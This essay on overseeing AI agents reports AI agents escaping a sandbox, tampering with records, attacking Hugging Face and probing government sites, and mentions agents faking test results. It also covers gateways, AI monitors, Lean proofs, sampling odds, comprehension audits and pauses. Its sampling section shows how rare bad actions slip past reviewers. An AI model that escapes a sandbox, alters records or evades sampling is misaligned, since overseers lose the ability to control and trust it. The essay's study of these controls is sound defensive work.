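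Willison (2026) wondered how OpenAI failed to notice that its agents had broken out of their sandbox. He passed on Martin Alderson's suggestion that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once. That may explain the lapse, but running more tests doesn't make this check much harder. An isolated test should make no outside connections, so a script can raise an alarm at the first one, however many tests are running. The alarm would fail if the agents got out through a service that the gateway allowed.

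*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known controls would have prevented the attack. It disagrees with security specialists who think companies need only apply 30-year-old methods, and expects more capable agents to escape control unless companies invest in better methods.

Ordinary logs can already be very detailed. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes free software that records coding agents' prompts, commands, file edits and approval decisions in a single format. But the software's maker says there is no agreed standard yet for writing rules that detect suspicious activity. A log can show that an agent deleted a folder, but a simple rule can't determine whether the user wanted it deleted.

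Agents may also tamper with records they can reach, as some of OpenAI's agents did. A gateway's log is more trustworthy if the gateway runs on a machine the agents can't change. Access keys raise a similar problem. In a talk that AI Engineer summarises, the speaker says an agent's sandbox often also contains the key that grants its access. The network company Tailscale wants the network to enforce permissions instead.

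Tailscale's chief executive, Avery Pennarun, says little of this is new to security specialists. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks companies should control agents' access on the same principles as human users'. He doesn't oppose AI monitors, though. In February 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would build its AI monitor, Watcher, into Tailscale's gateway.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't rule out harm, because a useful agent needs some permissions that it could misuse. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read the customer list and send messages, so it could send the list to a stranger. The company could let it reply only to the address that wrote to it, or let it only save drafts. SC Media's *AI isn't the problem. We are* (2026) covers security conferences where Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI recommended narrowing agents' tasks and tools in this way. Ben Hanson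 of the security company Zenity warned there that it is much harder to govern what an agent does with its permissions than to govern the permissions themselves.

Wider permissions also create more activity to check. Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* reports that Codenotary monitors three million agent interactions a day for its customers and flags about 7 per cent. Reading the 210,000 flagged interactions at two minutes each would take 7,000 hours a day, the work of 875 people on eight-hour days. In Semafor's *Amazon’s security chief says AI will demand more data monitoring*, Chet Kapoor expects that interpreting the records of agents' activity will take even more AI.

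*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes Anthropic engineers who have Claude watch each part of their software for anything strange. They still keep their ordinary alerts, but they say Claude detects subtle and novel problems that make those alerts seem "one-dimensional by comparison". Amazon, Codenotary and Anthropic all sell products in this market, but the claim is plausible because an ordinary alert detects only what somebody thought to write a rule for.

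Ordinary tools therefore work best when a company can write down nearly everything an agent is supposed to do. That is easy for an agent that renames invoices and very hard for one that does research. A company that wants to rely on these tools has to give its agents more jobs like renaming invoices and fewer like research.

### Proofs that software can check

For some work a company can ask for a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A check works like this:

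1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library calls a number even if it equals some number added to itself.
2. A person or a model writes a proof. If the two numbers are r + r and s + s, their sum is (r + s) + (r + s), which is again a number added to itself.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.
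4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof. Another command lists the assumptions behind it, which reveals any gap that the writer left open.

Nobody has to trust the proof's writer or even understand the proof. The kernel isn't a trained model, so someone who relies on it oversees the work without AI, even if AI found the proof.

thezvi's *AI #190* mentions that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in October 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that the results without them might contain errors. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, all 722 would take her about 15 years. Where there is a Lean proof, she can use Lean's kernel to check it and spend her time checking the statement and its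 definitions.

The release is good evidence that software can check AI's mathematics on a scale that people can't. But few other jobs have such exact questions, and even in mathematics, unformalised results still need a human referee.

A proof also doesn't show that the statement it proves is the right one. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so she also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Mathematicians can make similar mistakes. When Lean works with the whole numbers from zero up, it treats 3 − 5 as 0, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what its reader assumes.

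The statement to be proved is hardest to get right where oversight matters most. A company might like a proof that its agent never harms a customer, but nobody knows how to write "harm" as a formula. It could more realistically ask for a proof that the software around the agent never opens a file outside one folder. That proof would be useful, and people could understand exactly what had been proved.

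Proofs about software have been too expensive for most companies. The team that proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI may make such proofs much cheaper. Writing proofs is an unusually safe use of AI, since a bad proof fails the check and wastes only the time spent on it.

### Reading a sample

Most AI work comes without a proof, so somebody has to read it. If people read a random share *s* of all actions, their chance of seeing at least one of *n* bad ones is

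1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Number of bad actions | Chance of seeing one in a 1% sample | In a 0.1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Reading a sample of an AI agent's actions is a good way to find frequent problems, but not rare disasters. If an agent regularly fakes test results, someone reading 1 per cent of its actions will soon notice. But she has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the one action that wipes a hospital's records, and by the time she sees it, the records will already be gone.

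A company with very many agents can still have people check a random sample of decisions for repeated bad actions. At two minutes per decision, reading 1 per cent of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in a month would take about 1,900 full-time employees. Reading 0.01 per cent would take 19, and they would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a bad action that occurred 10,000 times.

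These numbers hold only if the reader recognises every bad action she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions in a 1 per cent sample falls from 63 to 39 per cent. The numbers also hold only if she samples actions one at a time, but an action often makes no sense without the ones before it. If she samples whole transcripts instead, and all 100 bad actions are in the same transcript, her chance falls to 1 per cent.

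She can improve her chances by reading more where a mistake would do more harm. A script could pick out commands that touch patient records, and she could read all of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. She shouldn't skip the rest altogether, because it would include any commands the script missed.

People also get ideas from reading documents themselves that they wouldn't get from a model's report. Sloan points out in *digital pantograph* that a model can read documents to answer people's questions, but people who read the documents themselves also think of new questions.

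### Comprehension audits

Reading agents' transcripts shows what the agents did, but not whether anyone at the company understands the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also examines changes to publicly available AI software. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines they reviewed fell to 36 per cent of its former level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46 per cent for the others. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and reviewers may have worked differently inside AI companies.

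The paper's remedy is to test the people. Auditors would examine a "contribution", meaning a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new way of training a model or a finished experiment. One contribution might include hundreds of agent runs. An audit would go like this:

1. Auditors follow the company's research from the inside. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.
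2. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to understand each important part, though nobody has to understand all of it.

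After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team can explain the work. A team that keeps failing loses its right to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place while they do. The company may not punish individuals for failing, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

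Auditors could discover that a company was losing its understanding of its own research by checking a small number of contributions. If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If each audit took two people a week, three full-time auditors could do 17 in three months. Rarer failures would be harder to find. If one contribution in 20 would fail, 17 audits would have only a 58 per cent chance of finding one, and the auditors would need 90 audits for a 99 per cent chance.

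The standard also exempts teams from explaining why a model behaves as it does, which no team could do at present. They only have to understand their design, code and methods well, and be reasonably familiar with their results. A team could therefore pass an audit of how it trained a model, even if the model later turned out to be deceptive.

Both the team and the auditors may use AI to learn about the work before the meeting. The audits would limit research to what people can understand with AI's help, which is less strict than limiting it to what they can check unaided. Nobody has tried these audits at an AI company yet, and the paper suggests starting with a pilot that can't stop releases. Regulators already test nuclear plant operators' knowledge, but specialists understand reactors much better than they understand AI models.

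### Pauses, pacing and a halt

AI companies slowed down for short periods in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic also temporarily paused some training (Kahn, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

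So companies do sometimes slow down, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. OpenAI's condition was about safeguards, which could include more AI monitors, so the company could meet it without reducing how much people had to check.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader measures in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's. Comprehension audits would need that access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand, and having evaluators present doesn't by itself slow AI development. In October, thezvi wrote that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still rising exponentially.

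*Comprehension Audits* also describes a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies use for research into making AI more capable. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait would directly help overseers, who could test a model before it began adding to the work they had to check. *AI as Normal Technology* argues instead for setting the pace through standards for how companies run themselves.

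*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than control. A widening gap isn't always dangerous, because safeguards may be stronger than needed, but it limits what a pause can achieve.

Suppose people can check exactly as much as AI produces today, but AI's output doubles every six months while people's capacity to check grows by 20 per cent a year. After a one-year pause in AI's growth, people could check 20 per cent more than AI produced. Once that growth resumed, AI's output would exceed what they could check in less than two months. A temporary pause is therefore most useful if people use it to build something lasting, such as better tools or a binding limit.

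The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that people can't learn by trial and error because they might not survive the first failure. It says the halt has to be international because if only one company or country stopped, others could carry on.

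In 2025 MIRI researchers drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used to train AI and ban research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's safe applications. The researchers accepted that the political will for such an agreement didn't yet exist.

Halting AI development would keep AI from becoming harder to oversee, but it wouldn't make existing agents easier to check. Underhill (2026), in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, makes this point about companies' security staff, who have to secure the agents already in use whatever AI's leaders decide. For people to check those agents without AI, companies would also have to run fewer of them or give them narrower jobs.

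### What the limits would cost

If only one company limits its AI, it may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. *Comprehension Audits* expects this pressure to weaken audits over time, and considers outside mandates the best protection. It also notes that companies compete to seem safe, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators. This competition works better for promises that cost little. Holding back a profitable model for six months because staff couldn't explain it would cost much more.

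Laws can limit AI to what people can check without putting law-abiding companies at a disadvantage to each other, but criminals will ignore the limit. In *AI agents introduced added danger, insecurity in 2026*, Higgins quotes Nidhi Aggarwal, formerly of the security company HackerOne, as saying that people can't secure their systems without AI. If attackers' agents probe a network thousands of times a minute, its defenders can't wait for someone to read each attempt.

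Defenders can still choose carefully what AI they use. *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*, an SC Media commentary for a company that runs security simulations, warns against giving untested security agents access to important systems. It reports that nearly 80 per cent of security leaders were highly confident in their AI defences, while teams of similar maturity scored 30 per cent for readiness in the company's tests. The company benefits from that finding, but tight permissions are sensible for defensive agents too.

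How much people would lose by limiting AI depends on the use. An AI system might propose a thousand new drugs in a day, but doctors still have to test the promising ones on patients for years, so having chemists check the proposals first would add little delay. People would lose much more where speed is the whole benefit, as in stopping an attack on a network, or where AI output is cheap, useful and mostly harmless, as in translating shop websites. Governments could exempt such uses by limiting only the most capable systems or the most dangerous permissions.

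### Would verifying a slowdown need AI?

Countries that agreed to a slowdown would want to know whether the others were keeping to it. Forethought and Carlsmith suggest that AI could help with this, but much of the work is counting. MIRI's draft relies on tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. Inspectors can match chips' serial numbers with sales records and measure a data centre's electricity use without AI.

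Establishing what the chips are computing is harder. An operator could keep a log of its training runs, and inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen parts and compare the results. Sampling suits this problem because a large training run consists of a huge number of similar steps. Someone hiding such a run would have to falsify many records, and inspectors would need to find only one false record.

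Research is harder to police than chips. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that once required eight times as much computing power. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and look for small teams working on better methods, who might need very few chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that advances like these could undermine their agreement.

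Whistleblowers and interviews would reveal some of this research, as they have revealed secret weapons programmes. Inspectors might want AI to search companies' code and messages for the rest. Inspectors would still be in a better position than today's overseers, because they would be looking for a few forbidden projects instead of judging everything AI produces, and people could investigate each project the AI reported.
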